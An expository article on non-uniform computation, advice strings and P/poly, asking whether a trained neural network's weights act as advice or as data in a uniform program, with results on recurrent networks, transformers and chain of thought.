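# Non-uniform computation, advice strings and memorized lookup tables in trained networks

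## Programs, circuits and advice strings

Non-uniform computation is a topic in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. In a uniform model of computation, one finite program handles inputs of every length. In a non-uniform model, each input length may have its own device, and the devices for lengths 10 and 11 need have nothing in common. Theorists took up non-uniform models partly because a hardware circuit also has a fixed number of inputs, and partly because they hoped circuits would be easier to reason about than programs. The same distinction now comes up in debates about trained neural networks. A network has a fixed number of parts and takes inputs up to a fixed size, so it resembles a circuit, but a short program runs it and its makers expect it to learn general rules. Whether a network is more like a circuit or a program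 matters for how much it can memorize and whether training favours simple rules over long lists of special cases.

### Adding two numbers

A program can add two whole numbers written in binary the way children learn to add at school. It starts at the right-hand column, adds the two digits and the carry, writes one digit down, carries the other, and moves one column to the left, repeating until the columns run out. The same few lines of code can add numbers of eight digits or a million. Longer numbers take more time because the loop runs more often, but the program stays the same length.

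A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has no loop. It has sixteen input wires, nine output wires and eight copies of a one-column adder, with the carry wire of each copy running into the next. The obvious column adder uses eleven AND, OR and NOT gates, so the whole circuit uses 88. It cannot handle a ninth column. Ladha and Singhal (2023) give the example of a 32-bit adder in *P/poly*, which is correct on numbers up to 32 bits and useless beyond. Larger numbers need a larger circuit, which can use a different method, such as carry lookahead. Arora and Barak (2007) explain in *Computational Complexity* that carry lookahead computes the carries in parallel, so it adds n-bit numbers in about log n steps, while the schoolbook chain needs n.

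The third device is a lookup table, which does no arithmetic. It has one row for each of the 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, takes up about 74 kilobytes, and reads off the stored sum. For 32-bit numbers, the table would need 2^64 rows and about 76 billion gigabytes. The circuit would grow to 352 gates, and the program would stay the same size.

The three devices give identical answers on all 8-bit inputs, so checking 8-bit sums cannot tell them apart. They differ in how long their descriptions are and in how they handle 9-bit inputs.

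### Turing machines and circuit families

The standard formal model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules, an unlimited tape divided into squares, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The same rules apply to inputs of every length. Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no problems about strings of bits, such as whether a string encodes a prime number. The class P contains the problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on inputs of length n stays below a fixed power of n.

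A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram without loops. It has n input nodes, one output node and a set of gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT of the values on their incoming wires. Its size is the number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Real chips use loops for memory, but according to Arora and Barak, a loop-free circuit of size proportional to C·T can do whatever a chip with C gates does in T time steps. The circuit contains a separate copy of the chip's gates for each step.

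A single circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a fair comparison with programs requires a circuit family, a sequence C_0, C_1, C_2, ... with one circuit for each input length. The circuits need not be related to one another. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, describes this as permission to run a different algorithm at every input length, and concedes that having infinitely many algorithms looks unrealistic. The defence is that practical software exploits upper bounds on the size of its inputs. For example, a program with a billion lines of code might quickly solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying lists of logical clauses, on every instance with fewer than a billion clauses. A theory that allows only one program for all input lengths cannot be used to ask whether such a program exists.

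Circuit families lose their extra power over polynomial-time programs if they must be P-uniform, meaning that one Turing machine, given the number n as a string of n ones, prints a description of C_n in polynomial time. Arora and Barak prove that P-uniform families solve exactly the problems in P. A single program can do the work of a P-uniform family by measuring its input, printing the circuit for that length and running it. Conversely, every polynomial-time program can be mechanically unrolled into a family of this kind. The schoolbook adders form a uniform family because one instruction, "chain n copies of the column adder", describes all of them.

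### Advice strings and the class P/poly

Lipton and Karp (1982), in *Turing machines that take advice*, described the extra power of circuit families in terms of programs. They kept the single Turing machine and gave it a second input, the advice string a_n. This string depends only on the length n of the input, so all 2^n inputs of length n share it. A suitable string must exist for each n, but nobody has to be able to compute it.

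The class P/poly has two definitions. In terms of circuits, a problem belongs to P/poly if some circuit family solves it and C_n has at most p(n) gates, for some polynomial p. In terms of advice, a problem belongs to P/poly if there are a polynomial-time machine M and advice strings a_n of at most p(n) bits such that, for every input x of length n,

M(x, a_n) = 1 exactly when the right answer for x is yes.

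To convert circuits into advice, let a_n be a description of C_n. By Arora and Barak's count, a circuit of size S can be described in 9·S·log S bits, so a polynomial-size circuit gives an advice string of polynomial length. The machine M reads this description and simulates the circuit, computing the value of one gate after another. The same simulator works for every problem in P/poly because only the advice depends on the problem.

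A machine with advice can be converted back into circuits using a grid, as the University of Waterloo's *Non-Uniform Computation* sets out in detail. The top row shows the machine's whole tape at the start, and each later row shows the tape after one more step. In every row, the square under the head is also marked with the machine's current state. The head moves at most one square at a time, so the content of any square depends on only three squares in the row above, and a small fixed group of gates can compute it. A machine that runs for t steps on s squares of tape therefore becomes a circuit of size proportional to s·t. The top row contains the input x and the advice a_n. The bits of x remain inputs to the circuit, but the advice is the same for every x of length n, so its bits can be wired in as constants.

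Moshkovitz (2016), in *Circuits and Karp-Lipton*, describes two ways to make the circuit and Turing machine models equivalent. If a Turing machine must be able to print the circuits in polynomial time, the circuits decide exactly the languages in P. If polynomial-time Turing machines are instead given advice of polynomial length, they decide exactly the languages in P/poly, as polynomial-size circuits do.

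### An undecidable problem with one bit of advice

The clearest example of the power of advice involves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing proved that no program answers it correctly in every case. In the unary version, each instance is a string of n ones, where the binary digits of n encode a program and its input. The answer is yes if that program halts on that input. The unary version is also undecidable, because a program that solved it would solve the ordinary halting problem too.

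One bit of advice per input length is enough to solve the unary halting problem. Let a_n be 1 if the program that n encodes halts, and 0 if it runs forever. On an input of length n, the machine checks that the input consists only of ones and then outputs a_n. The circuits are also small. If a_n is 1, C_n computes the AND of all its inputs, and if a_n is 0, C_n always outputs 0. Each circuit is trivial to build given a_n, but no algorithm can compute a_n for every n.

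No finite device, including a neural network, solves an undecidable problem by being non-uniform. In the example, only the infinite sequence of bits is undecidable. Up to any fixed length there are finitely many bits, and an ordinary program could contain them all. The inputs are also extremely long, because under the unary coding a question about a 1,000-bit program needs roughly 2^1000 ones.

*A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, a handout for an MIT cryptography course, treats advice as a model of precomputation. One attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a widely used scheme, first does a large computation on a mathematical group that many people share, then uses the result to break each individual exchange quickly. Training a network also happens once and produces weights that are used on many later inputs, so some writers call trained weights advice.

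### One string for all inputs of a length

A single advice string has to work for every input of a given length n, and randomized algorithms show how such a string can exist. Suppose an algorithm flips coins and errs on any given input with probability at most 1/3. Repeating it a number of times proportional to n and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error on a given input to below e^(−n). There are 2^n inputs of length n, so a random sequence of coin flips fails on at least one of them with probability below 2^n/e^n, which is less than 1. Some sequence must therefore be right on all of them, and that sequence can be the advice.

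Number theorists know an advice string for testing primes. The Miller–Rabin test checks a number using a randomly drawn "base", which fails to detect a composite number at most a quarter of the time. For numbers below 2^64, the twelve primes from 2 to 37 together detect every composite when used as bases, so the test needs neither random draws nor a lookup table with 2^64 rows.

Most functions have no such short description. A yes-or-no function on n bits has a truth table of 2^n answers, and Ladha and Singhal observe that 2^n bits of advice are enough for any problem, since the advice can be the table itself. Polynomial advice is far shorter. For n = 20, advice of length n^2 has 400 bits, while the table has 1,048,576. For a fixed machine, 400 bits of advice can select at most 2^400 of the 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions on 20 bits.

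Arora and Barak give the corresponding count for circuits. There are at most 2^(0.9·2^n) circuits of size up to 2^n/(10n) and 2^(2^n) functions, so the share of functions with a circuit that small is below 2^(−0.1·2^n). For n = 20, the size limit is about 5,200 and the share is less than one in 2^104,000. A random function therefore almost certainly needs a circuit not much smaller than its table.

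Polynomial advice can still hold a sparse table. If the number of inputs of length n with the answer yes is bounded by a polynomial in n, the advice can list them all, and the machine answers no to any input not on the list. A problem in P/poly cannot have a truth table that is both dense and patternless. Williams writes that a function with a polynomial-size circuit has a truth table that is "highly compressible and regular".

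### Program length and Solomonoff's prior

Kolmogorov complexity gives "compressible" an exact meaning. Fix a universal machine U, a Turing machine that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal machine U. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(m−k) programs shorter than m − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of length m compress by more than k bits. Choosing a different U changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, although for short strings that constant can dominate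 the value of K(x). No algorithm computes K(x) for every x.

Given the machine M, the number n and the advice string a_n, a short program can run M on all 2^n inputs and print the truth table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of a_n plus little more than the few bits needed to specify M and n. The converse fails because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time. For example, a short program can print the first million bits of the unary halting sequence if it contains the number of ones among them, which fits in 20 bits. It runs the million computations side by side, waits until that many have stopped, and then prints the sequence. As the sequence grows, the running time of such a program exceeds any computable bound.

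In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on program length. A predictor has seen some data and must decide how far to believe each hypothesis that would explain them. Solomonoff's answer starts from a prior, an assignment of weights before any data arrive, in which each program p gets weight 2^(−|p|). The prior weight of a string x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x:

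M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

(Here M is a measure on strings, not the machine above.) The programs use a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the total weight cannot exceed 1. The shortest program contributes the largest single term. Discussions of neural networks usually use a simpler form, in which a hypothesis h gets weight proportional to 2^(−K(h)). Both M and this simpler form are program-length priors.

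Each extra bit in a program halves its prior weight, so thirty extra bits divide it by about a billion. A copy of the plain addition program might add correctly except for one arbitrary pair of 8-bit numbers, for which it returns an arbitrary wrong sum. Building the answer for one particular input into a program is called hard-coding. The copy must contain the two 8-bit numbers and a 9-bit answer, about 25 bits in all, plus a line of code to check for the numbers, so its prior weight is lower by a factor of at least about 33 million. If the data contain the wrong sum, the ranking reverses, because the plain program fails to predict the data and is ruled out, however short it is.

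A loop's body adds to a program's length only once, however often the loop runs. A circuit needs a separate copy of the body for each pass, as in the eight column adders, and every copy adds to the circuit's size. A measure of simplicity suited to programs can therefore rank functions differently from one suited to circuits. Neural networks have features of both programs and circuits.

### A transformer's forward pass as a circuit

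The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the computation in full. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. It then applies a fixed number of layers.

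Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, each position computes three vectors from its own: a query, a key and a value. The product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The position then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to its vector. In current text-generating models, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward part handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

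That single run from input to output is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the software appends the new token to the sequence and runs another forward pass. Training sets the numbers in the matrices, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example.

A forward pass on a fixed number of tokens, n, can be unrolled into a circuit in the same way as the addition loop. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token takes log2 V bits, rounded up (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*), so the circuit has n times that many input wires. A computer stores every number inside the network in a limited number of bits, so each addition, multiplication or exponential is a finite operation that a small block of gates can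 carry out. Connecting the blocks so that each layer's outputs feed the next layer's inputs gives a circuit for the whole pass. The weights enter as constants in the wiring, as the advice did in the grid construction.

Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 3,000 gates. A model with a trillion weights that uses every weight once per token would therefore need roughly 3 × 10^15 gates per token for its multiplications. This circuit is huge but shallow, because the number of layers does not grow with the input. Averaging over n positions at constant depth also requires majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size that use majority gates define the class TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers stay within TC0 when they answer in a single forward pass and their numbers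 have on the order of log n bits.

The circuit for 1,000 tokens and the circuit for 2,000 tokens contain the same weights, repeated at more positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore treat the transformer as a device for inputs of any length, like a Turing machine, and consider only uniform circuits. An actual model stops at its context window, and Strobl and colleagues acknowledge that with a maximum length, every language is finite and many of the classes that theorists want to compare become identical. They still assume unbounded lengths, because context windows keep growing and some of the theoretical limits already appear on short inputs. For example, transformers have failed to learn whether a string contains an odd number of ones, even on strings of only 2 to 50 bits. Strobl and colleagues also distinguish this idealization from constructions in which the weights change with the input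 length n. Obtaining such a transformer by training would require training a new network for each maximum length.

### How much of a table would fit

A lookup table can in principle reproduce any behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and the only obstacle is its size. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n different inputs of n tokens. If V is 100,000, a typical order of magnitude, there are 10^100 inputs of twenty tokens, or about a sentence, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For a full window of 256,000 tokens, there are 10^1,280,000 inputs.

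If a trillion weights of 16 bits each did nothing except store a table, they would hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Each row of the table needs 17 bits to store its answer, the next token. A complete table for two-token inputs has 10^10 rows and needs 1.7 × 10^11 bits, about one per cent of the space. A complete table for three-token inputs has 10^15 rows and needs about a thousand times more space than the weights provide. So one of the larger networks in existence could not hold a full table of next tokens for three-token inputs, and it cannot process paragraphs of text by storing an answer for every possible paragraph.

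The same weights could, however, store a list of selected inputs. A row containing a twenty-token input and its next token takes 21 × 17 = 357 bits, so about 45 billion rows would fit. That is a tiny fraction of the 10^100 possible inputs, but it is still a large number of memorized sentences. As far as storage goes, a network could use part of its weights for general rules and part for a long list of exceptions.

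## The view that trained weights are an advice string

In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that neural networks make non-uniformity important in practice for the first time. Until recently, it rarely helped anyone compute anything. Advice can replace an algorithm's coin flips, for instance, but a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a few random bits into many that pass for random, would probably do the same job. Training, by contrast, is a long offline computation that produces weights the network reuses on every input. When developers build a larger network, they train it again and get different weights. On this view, each trained network is one circuit in a non-uniform family, and its weights are the advice that describes the circuit.

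### Expensive training and cheap use

The relative sizes of the weights and the code fit the analogy. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, while the code for a forward pass needs only a few hundred lines and can run many different models. P/poly similarly separates a general simulator from problem-specific advice. The analogy also fits the difference in computation between training a model and using it. One commenter on Fortnow's post estimated that training successive models took from 10^19 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. A trillion-weight network that uses every weight performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes as much computation as generating 50 trillion tokens.

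Another commenter pictured an all-powerful supervisor with little attention to spare, who won't answer individual questions but provides one general advice string for each input size. An AI company could likewise spend trillions of dollars computing the best answer to a single question, or spend the same money once on advice that helps with every question. The commenter noted that this picture assumes training is not efficient, or at least not in practice. If a polynomial-time program could produce the weights for every input size, the circuits would form a P-uniform family and solve only problems in P.

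Advice can add power even when an ordinary algorithm produces it, provided the algorithm is slow. One example is a variant of the halting problem in which the input is a string of n ones and the question is whether the program that n encodes stops within 2^n steps. Unlike the full halting problem, this one is decidable, because a machine can run the program for 2^n steps and check whether it has stopped. But no algorithm answers correctly for every n in time polynomial in n. With one bit of advice for each n, a machine can answer at once, and a slow computation can produce that bit beforehand.

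The definition of advice allows a new string for every input length, but a language model uses the same weights for all lengths up to its context window, and some of Fortnow's commenters rejected the analogy for this reason. A stricter definition in *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) removes part of this mismatch by requiring the advice for length n to work on every input of length up to n. This leaves P/poly unchanged, because n strings of polynomial length, joined end to end, still have polynomial length. A model's weights can then count as advice for every length up to the context window, and a successor with a longer window has new advice. One commenter who defended the analogy argued that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 more drastically than a circuit for multiplying large integers differs from one for smaller integers, but admitted that they probably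 couldn't formalize the difference.

### A weight with infinitely many digits

The oldest theorem behind the view predates language models. Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, so that a network of fixed size can run for any number of steps. The input arrives one bit at a time. At each step, unit i takes the new value

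x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij·x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij·u_j(t) + c_i ),

where the x_j are the current values of the units, the u_j are the incoming bits, and a, b and c are weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. The number of units and the weights stay the same for inputs of every length.

If the weights are rational numbers, these networks solve exactly the problems in P in polynomial time. A Turing machine can do the arithmetic on the weights, and a network can simulate a Turing machine by storing the tape in the digits of a unit's value. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks solve exactly the problems in P/poly. One irrational weight is enough, because its digits can encode an entire circuit family.

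Siegelmann and Sontag write that weight in base 9 and use only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A 6 starts a level of a circuit, and a 0 starts a gate. The next two digits give the gate's type: 42 for AND, 44 for OR and 22 for NOT. Each node in the level below then gets one digit, a 4 if it feeds into the gate and a 2 if it does not. A level with one AND gate that has two inputs is therefore written 604244. An 8 separates one circuit from the next.

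The gaps between the digits let the units read each digit exactly. To find the leading digit of a stored number q, four units compute σ(9q − 1), σ(9q − 3), σ(9q − 5) and σ(9q − 7), and the network doubles their sum. If the leading digit is 4, then 9q lies between 4 and 5. The units that subtract 1 and 3 output 1, the units that subtract 5 and 7 output 0, and the doubled sum is 4. If the code also used odd digits, 9q could fall between 3 and 4, and the unit that subtracts 3 would output a fraction. A similar sum deletes the leading digit and moves the others up one place.

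On an input of length n, sixteen units read through the digits, counting 8s until they reach the circuit for length n. Fewer than a thousand other units then simulate that circuit on the input. For circuits of size S(n), the process takes time of order n·S(n)^2, partly because the network has to read past the circuits for all shorter lengths.

The reverse direction, from networks to circuits, depends on how fast errors grow. Truncating a weight introduces an error that each step can multiply by at most a constant factor, so a run of T steps gives the correct result if the weights are accurate to a number of bits proportional to T. For a network that runs in polynomial time, this is a polynomial number of bits for each input length, and those bits can serve as advice. In exponential time, a network can read whole truth tables out of the weight and solve any problem.

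Actual networks have no such weights. A 16-bit weight has room for only five base-9 digits, one fewer than the code for the single AND gate above. Cabessa and Strozecki, in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), point out that advice of bounded length adds no power, because an ordinary program can contain it. They also cite results showing that random noise in the units' values reduces these networks to the power of finite automata (machines with a fixed amount of memory) or less. Siegelmann and Sontag show that for any running time, a small enough error does not change the result, but they estimate that the precision that guarantees this grows in proportion to the running time.

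A network can also get the bits without infinite precision, from weights that change as it runs. Cabessa and Strozecki describe such "evolving" networks, which solve exactly P/poly in polynomial time even if each weight can only be 0 or 1. The network needs an unlimited supply of new bits, which can come from the digits of one number or from a succession of simple weights. The changing weights are closer to what Fortnow had in mind, although his weights change from one model to the next, whereas these change during a single computation.

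### How much information the weights contain

An irrational weight need not contain useful advice. The digits of √2 never settle into a repeating pattern, but a short program computes the first n of them in polynomial time, so a network with √2 among its weights can do no more than one whose weights are all fractions. Balcázar and colleagues made this exact with a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also limits running time. They measure how many bits a universal machine needs, in addition to the number n, to print the first n digits of a weight in polynomial time.

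If a constant number of bits is enough, networks running in polynomial time solve exactly P. If the number of bits grows like log n, they solve P/log, the problems that polynomial-time machines solve with advice of logarithmic length. With no restriction, they solve P/poly. There are infinitely many classes in between, each strictly larger than the one below. For example, networks with log n bits can solve problems that networks with log log n bits cannot. Balcázar and colleagues separate two such classes by taking an incompressible sequence of bits and spreading it thinly through a very long string. A network with too few bits cannot answer questions about that string, because if it could, it would provide a way to compress the sequence.

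The view that weights are advice therefore becomes quantitative, with the length of the advice equal to the amount of information that can be extracted from the weights in the available time. The theorem also shows that networks with computable weights, and no limit on the time taken to compute them, solve exactly the decidable problems in P/poly. These include the halting question with a limit of 2^n steps, which lies outside P. This case would cover any infinite sequence of weights that a training program generated from computable data.

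### Advice in a transformer's input

A transformer can receive its advice as text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) introduced "advice transformers" in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, by analogy with Turing machines that take advice. The input is a question of length n plus an advice string of polynomial length. The transformer's weights are the same for all n, and its internal numbers have on the order of log n bits.

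Merrill and Sabharwal let the advice be a description of a circuit and build a transformer that evaluates it. The description has a token for each input, followed by the gates in order. Each gate has a threshold, a direction (at least or at most) and pointers to the nodes that feed into it. AND, OR and NOT are gates of this type. For example, an AND of two inputs outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. The transformer uses two layers for each level of the circuit, so a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d. In the first of the two layers, every pointer fetches the value of the node it points to. In the second, every gate averages the values its pointers fetched and compares the average with its threshold.

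The schoolbook circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers has 88 gates and is about 20 gates deep, so it would need about 40 layers. Its description would take fewer than 11,000 tokens, even though the notation writes the pointer to node 100 as a row of 100 ones.

Since a TC0 family has constant depth and polynomial size, a single transformer can run the whole family if it is given a description of the circuit for each input length. Advice transformers can therefore solve every problem in non-uniform TC0, including some undecidable ones. Without advice, they can solve only decidable problems, and Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with fixed weights and log precision can solve only problems in uniform TC0.

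This result describes prompts better than it describes weights. Developers often put the same long instructions in front of every user's message, and these instructions are advice in the technical sense because they do not depend on the message that follows. The construction shows that a transformer can follow advice, but Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights by hand, and a network trained on ordinary text need not contain anything like their construction.

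### One gate per token

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma put the advice into the weights. They study chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and prove that transformers with polynomially many such steps can solve exactly the problems in P/poly. This holds even if every number in the network has a constant number of bits, and the network's width, the length of the vector at each position, only has to grow like log n.

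The construction computes one gate per generated token. In this model, the vectors that mark token positions are part of the trained weights. Li and colleagues use the vector at each position to store the next gate's type and the numbers of the two nodes that feed into it. Attention fetches the values of those two nodes, the feed-forward part computes the gate, and the network writes the result as the next token, where later gates can look it up.

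To evaluate a circuit that computes "x2 and not x1", the network first writes the value of "not x1", then reads that token together with x2 and writes their AND. The 88-gate adder would take 88 such steps. Each position needs about 24 bits to identify the current node, the next gate's type and its two inputs, so the adder's wiring fits into about 2,100 bits of weights.

Without intermediate steps, the transformers are much weaker. With constant precision, a single forward pass can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. With logarithmic precision and polynomial width, it can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Generating O(log n) intermediate tokens does not help, because there are only polynomially many possible sequences of them and a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel.

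All these classes are non-uniform, because Li and colleagues allow a different set of weights θ_n for every input length n. They also trained a separate network for each length in their experiments. When asked to compose a sequence of permutations of five objects, networks that had to answer directly were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while networks trained to write out the partial compositions could do the task. Chain of thought also gave large improvements on repeated squaring and on evaluating random circuits, especially in networks with few layers. These tasks don't need advice, because each has a short program that works at every length, so the experiments are evidence that additional steps help. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training can fill the weights with an arbitrary circuit. Many current language models also compute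 positions from a formula, so they lack the trained position vectors in which this construction stores its advice.

### Precision and changing weights

The theorems differ in what they assume about precision and about whether the weights can change with the input length n.

| Network | Precision | Weights change with n? | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent, rational weights, polynomial time (Siegelmann and Sontag) | Finite weights, unlimited digits in the units' values | No | P |
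| Recurrent, real weights, polynomial time (Siegelmann and Sontag) | Unlimited | No | P/poly |
| Recurrent, real weights of limited complexity, polynomial time (Balcázar and colleagues) | Unlimited | No | Classes from P to P/poly |
| Transformer with advice in its input (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Order of log n bits | No, but the advice does | At least non-uniform TC0 |
| Transformer, single forward pass (Li and colleagues) | Order of log n bits | Yes | TC0 |
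| Transformer, polynomially many chain-of-thought steps (Li and colleagues) | Constant | Yes | P/poly |

In every row that goes beyond uniform computation, longer inputs bring new information, from further digits of a weight, a longer text or a new set of weights. One trained model has a fixed number of weights with a fixed number of bits each, so it provides a single finite string. Applying the theorems to real networks therefore requires considering, as Fortnow does, the succession of models that developers train as budgets grow. However, developers do not choose a new model's weights to extend a circuit family for one particular problem, and the succession may not continue. The theorems establish how much such a succession could compute in principle.

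### Lower bounds against non-uniform circuits

Fortnow also argues from what theorists have failed to rule out. He takes TC0 as a rough model of neural networks and notes that, as of October 2025, nobody could prove that NEXP lies outside non-uniform TC0. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time. One example is whether three colours are enough for a graph with exponentially many nodes, given only a small circuit that describes its connections. Fortnow would find it incredibly surprising if TC0 circuits could solve even all of P, but he argues that mathematicians had proved no useful limit on what shallow circuits can do with the right advice. This is weak evidence that networks are powerful, because they could be weak without anyone having proved it, and a lower bound about ever longer inputs would not constrain a network with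 a fixed context window. Fortnow also relies on what networks actually do, which is better evidence.

Theorists do have lower bounds for weaker circuits. No AC0 family can tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, whatever its advice. Ryan Williams proved that NEXP is not contained in ACC0, which extends AC0 with gates that test whether a sum is divisible by a fixed number. Progress is slow because a proof has to rule out every circuit for a given input length, including circuits with no recognizable pattern. A counting argument shows that almost all functions need enormous circuits, but it does not identify one. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, a 2026 paper on functions that need circuits almost as large as possible, says that non-uniformity makes such functions "apparently extremely difficult" to construct.

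AI systems proved many long-standing conjectures in the autumn of 2026, so older claims that a problem is open need checking. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In a post the next day, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson took comfort in what was missing, including proofs that P ≠ NP and that NEXP is not contained in P/poly. The latter would also separate NEXP from TC0, because P/poly contains TC0. Separating NEXP from TC0 alone would be a weaker result, and Aaronson's remark does not cover it.

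On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound against another type of non-uniform circuit, the arithmetic circuit. Its gates add and multiply numbers, and each matrix size can have a different circuit. The theorem concerns the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, explains that no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size compute it. Boolean circuits can also manipulate the individual bits of the numbers, and the proof does not exclude a faster method that uses those bits. The theorem does not imply P ≠ NP, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) also stresses. It also does not by itself place NEXP outside TC0, whose gates work on bits.

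*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) proves that if two hypotheses hold, some problem in NE, a subclass of NEXP, needs Boolean circuits with more than 2^n/(2n) gates. The first hypothesis is that a certain universal family of polynomials has small arithmetic circuits. The second is that a nondeterministic algorithm can recognize unsatisfiable Boolean circuits somewhat faster than by trying every input. The lower bound would put NEXP outside P/poly, and therefore outside TC0.

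## The view that a trained network is a uniform computation

A short program applies the same trained weights to an input of ten tokens or ten thousand, so a network gets no new advice as its inputs get longer. Critics of the advice picture conclude that a network is an ordinary program that contains a lot of data.

### One recipe for circuits of every length

The circuits for inputs of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens share the same weights, so one procedure should be able to construct both. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for transformers whose internal numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. Their proof relies heavily on lookup tables.

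The first step of the proof is to show that a suitable circuit exists for each n. The vector at each position has c·log n bits for some constant c, so it can take only n^c values, and any function of it fits in a table of polynomial size. The circuit for the table has an AND gate for each possible value, which outputs 1 when the input matches that value. Each output bit has an OR gate that takes input from the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. Counting the NOT gates, the circuit has depth three. An attention score depends on two vectors, so its table has n^(2c) rows. If n is 1,024 and each vector has 20 bits, the table has 2^40 rows, or about a trillion.

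Attention also adds up n numbers, which majority gates can do in constant depth D. A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)·d, which does not depend on n.

So far the result is non-uniform, because a table exists for any function, including functions that no program can compute. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, had proved a non-uniform bound of this kind for saturated attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score. They let each component be any function whose output is not much longer than its input. With exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, such transformers can recognize every formal language, even undecidable ones. Attention gathers the whole input at one position, and an arbitrary function there, which need not be computable, supplies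 the answer.

To get a uniform bound, Merrill and Sabharwal require each component to be computable in memory proportional to the length of its input, which is on the order of log n bits. A Turing machine with that much memory can print the circuit for any n. It counts through the possible values of a vector, computes the function on each one and prints the matching gates. It pads every block to the same number of gates, so it can calculate a gate's number from the layer and position instead of storing it. Strobl (2023) made the bound for saturated attention uniform in the same way in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*.

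A similar result holds for networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) proves that if a polynomial-time Turing machine prints the network for each input length, the networks solve exactly the problems in P. The main step is to show that if the network's description has T bits, no value in the network needs more than about T^2 bits, so an ordinary program can do the arithmetic.

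A defender of the advice picture can accept all of this. Uniformity requires only that the machine that prints the transformer's circuits have a finite description, and that description has to include the weights. For a trillion-weight model, it consists of a few hundred lines of code and two terabytes of constants, which are the same for every input length. The proof also assumes that the weights do not change with n, so it does not settle whether a succession of retrained models should count as one family. Finally, the machine needs a formula for encoding positions. A model that instead learned a separate vector for each position has no vectors for positions beyond the last one it learned.

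### Finite networks and asymptotic classes

Another objection applies to both sides. A single network with a maximum input length computes a finite function, and classes such as P and TC0 do not restrict finite functions. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions of up to 1,000 bits. If the answer to every longer question is defined to be no, the whole problem is in TC0, because a finite set of tables covers the short inputs. If the answers to longer questions instead encode the unary halting problem, the whole problem is undecidable. The network is right about every input it can read in both cases, so its behaviour is not evidence for either class.

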